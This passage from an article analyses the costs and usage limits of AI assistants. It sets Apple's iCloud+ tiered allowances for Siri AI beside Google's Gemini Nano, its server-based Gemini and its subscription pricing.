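|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | standard | 20 | n/a |
| 50 GB | $0.99 | standard | 20 | n/a |
| 200 GB | $2.99 | up to 2 times | 40 | 0.50 cents |
| 2 TB | $9.99 | up to 5 times | 100 | 0.42 cents |
| 6 TB | $29.99 | up to 10 times | 200 | 0.56 cents |
| 12 TB | $59.99 | up to 20 times | 400 | 0.53 cents |

MacTrast's *iCloud+ Subscribers to Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits* gives the price of the smallest plan. IT之家 gives the others and reports that Apple isn't changing them for now.

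Half a cent is many times what a short answer costs on DeepSeek's servers but close to the rough 2025 average for a free ChatGPT prompt. Whether Apple makes money on a heavy user therefore depends on what its requests cost. Someone on the 2-terabyte plan who used all 100 passes every day would cost Apple $2.40 a month at 0.08 cents per pass and $13.20 at 0.44 cents, which is more than the plan's price. Most subscribers will use far fewer passes, and many pay mainly for storage.

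A question can also use more than one pass, since Siri AI may contact the servers several times to answer it. Finding a nearby bookstore that was open took two, according to IT之家, and complex tasks take two or three. Twenty passes would cover about ten questions that take two passes each, and an average ChatGPT user sent fewer than five prompts a day in mid-2025. Gizchina's *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (2026) still suggests that people start counting their requests. Each device has its own allowance, so someone with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac has three. Apple could change the numbers before release, and its usage terms let it change them at any time afterwards.

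The limit mainly affects Apple's worst-case cost. At $0.0008 a request, a device that used 320 passes every day would cost Apple $93 a year, compared with $5.84 for one that used 20. Apple says limits may also depend on how complex a request is and how busy the system is. A company that can turn requests away at the busiest hour needs fewer chips that sit idle the rest of the day.

The limits also give a rough ranking of what Apple finds expensive:

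- **Timers and calendar events** are free without limit. They need little or no work from a large model.
- **Siri AI questions** get 20 passes a day, and picture tools get 10, according to the leak.
- **Cloud models in Shortcuts and in other companies' apps** get five a day. Shortcuts is Apple's tool for automating tasks, and an automated task can send requests while its owner is asleep.
- **AFM 3 Cloud Pro in Shortcuts** isn't available at all on the free and 50-gigabyte plans. This is the model that runs on Google's machines, where Apple presumably pays for its use.
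- **Summaries of home security video** cover one camera on the 2-terabyte plan, two on the 6-terabyte plan and five on the largest. A camera can produce clips all day without anybody asking a question.

Parekh said the cost of the servers appears in Apple's Services expenses, and iCloud+ fees count as Services revenue. Existing subscribers will get a larger allowance without paying more, so new income has to come from people who upgrade. If about 28 million people moved from no plan to the $2.99 one, Apple would take in $1 billion a year, before the cost of their storage and requests. That is about 4 percent of the estimated 700 million devices, which doesn't seem unrealistic. But Apple isn't offering the larger allowances everywhere and hasn't given a reason, according to AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026).

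### What Google runs on the phone

Google owns the model that Apple has to pay for. It also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, so it avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin. Its engineers can adjust the model, the chips and the serving software to suit each other. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year.

Google has much less control over phones than Apple does, because Samsung, Xiaomi and others build most Android devices and decide how much memory to put in them. That is one reason fewer than one in twenty Android devices could run Gemini Nano in April, while more than a quarter of Apple's devices can probably use Siri AI.

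Google therefore gives Nano a narrow set of jobs and doesn't depend on it for the assistant. Nano summarizes recordings, suggests replies, warns of likely scams during phone calls and describes pictures for blind users. Developers can use it in their own apps without paying for each request, though Google limits each app's use to save battery. A question to the Gemini assistant normally goes to Google's servers, and the app needs only 2 gigabytes of memory, a sixth of what Google recommends for the newest Nano.

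Apple offers Siri AI only on devices with a capable chip, which keeps about 1.8 billion older or simpler devices off its servers and gives their owners a reason to upgrade. Google offers Gemini on nearly any phone and pays for the servers to support them all.

Google also has private servers for a few features. In November 2025 it announced Private AI Compute, which resembles Apple's system but uses Google's own TPUs. The first features to use it were Magic Cue, which shows relevant details from a Pixel owner's messages and email, and summaries in the Recorder app. Ordinary Gemini conversations run on Google's normal servers, where Google can reuse cached text between turns and, depending on the user's settings, store the conversations.

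### What Google gives away and what it charges for

Since October, free Gemini users have had only the small Flash-Lite model. Apple plans to limit how many requests a free user can send, while Google has mainly limited the quality of the model that answers them. Google's approach suits a company that wants people to keep using its assistant, since someone who reaches a request limit may switch to ChatGPT.

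Google can afford this because of its advertising revenue. The Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025. If each cost $5.70 a year, as a free ChatGPT user did in 2025, the total would be $4.3 billion. That is 1.6 percent of the $265 billion that Google's parent company took in from advertising in 2024. The estimate is probably high, because OpenAI's figure is per weekly user, and people who open the app once a month ask far fewer questions.

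Google sells monthly plans that offer better models and higher limits, while Apple's plans mostly allow more requests to the same models. In early 2026, Google's American prices were $7.99 for AI Plus, $19.99 for AI Pro and $249.99 for AI Ultra, all including online storage. AI Pro cost twice as much as Apple's 2-terabyte plan.

Google Home speakers, like Amazon's, rely on a model that runs on a server. In October 2025 Google began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on speakers going back to 2016. The upgrade is free, as are commands, questions, timers and music. Google Home Premium, which started at $10 a month, adds Gemini Live, which allows back-and-forth conversations that can use a model for minutes at a time.

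A $20 version adds written descriptions of what the security cameras record and lets people search the video by asking questions. If a camera records 50 ten-second clips a day, and each takes 2,600 tokens to read and 50 to describe, that costs about $1.36 a month at Flash-Lite's list price, or $6.80 for five cameras. Google and Apple both offer this feature only in paid plans, though it costs far less than the price of either plan.
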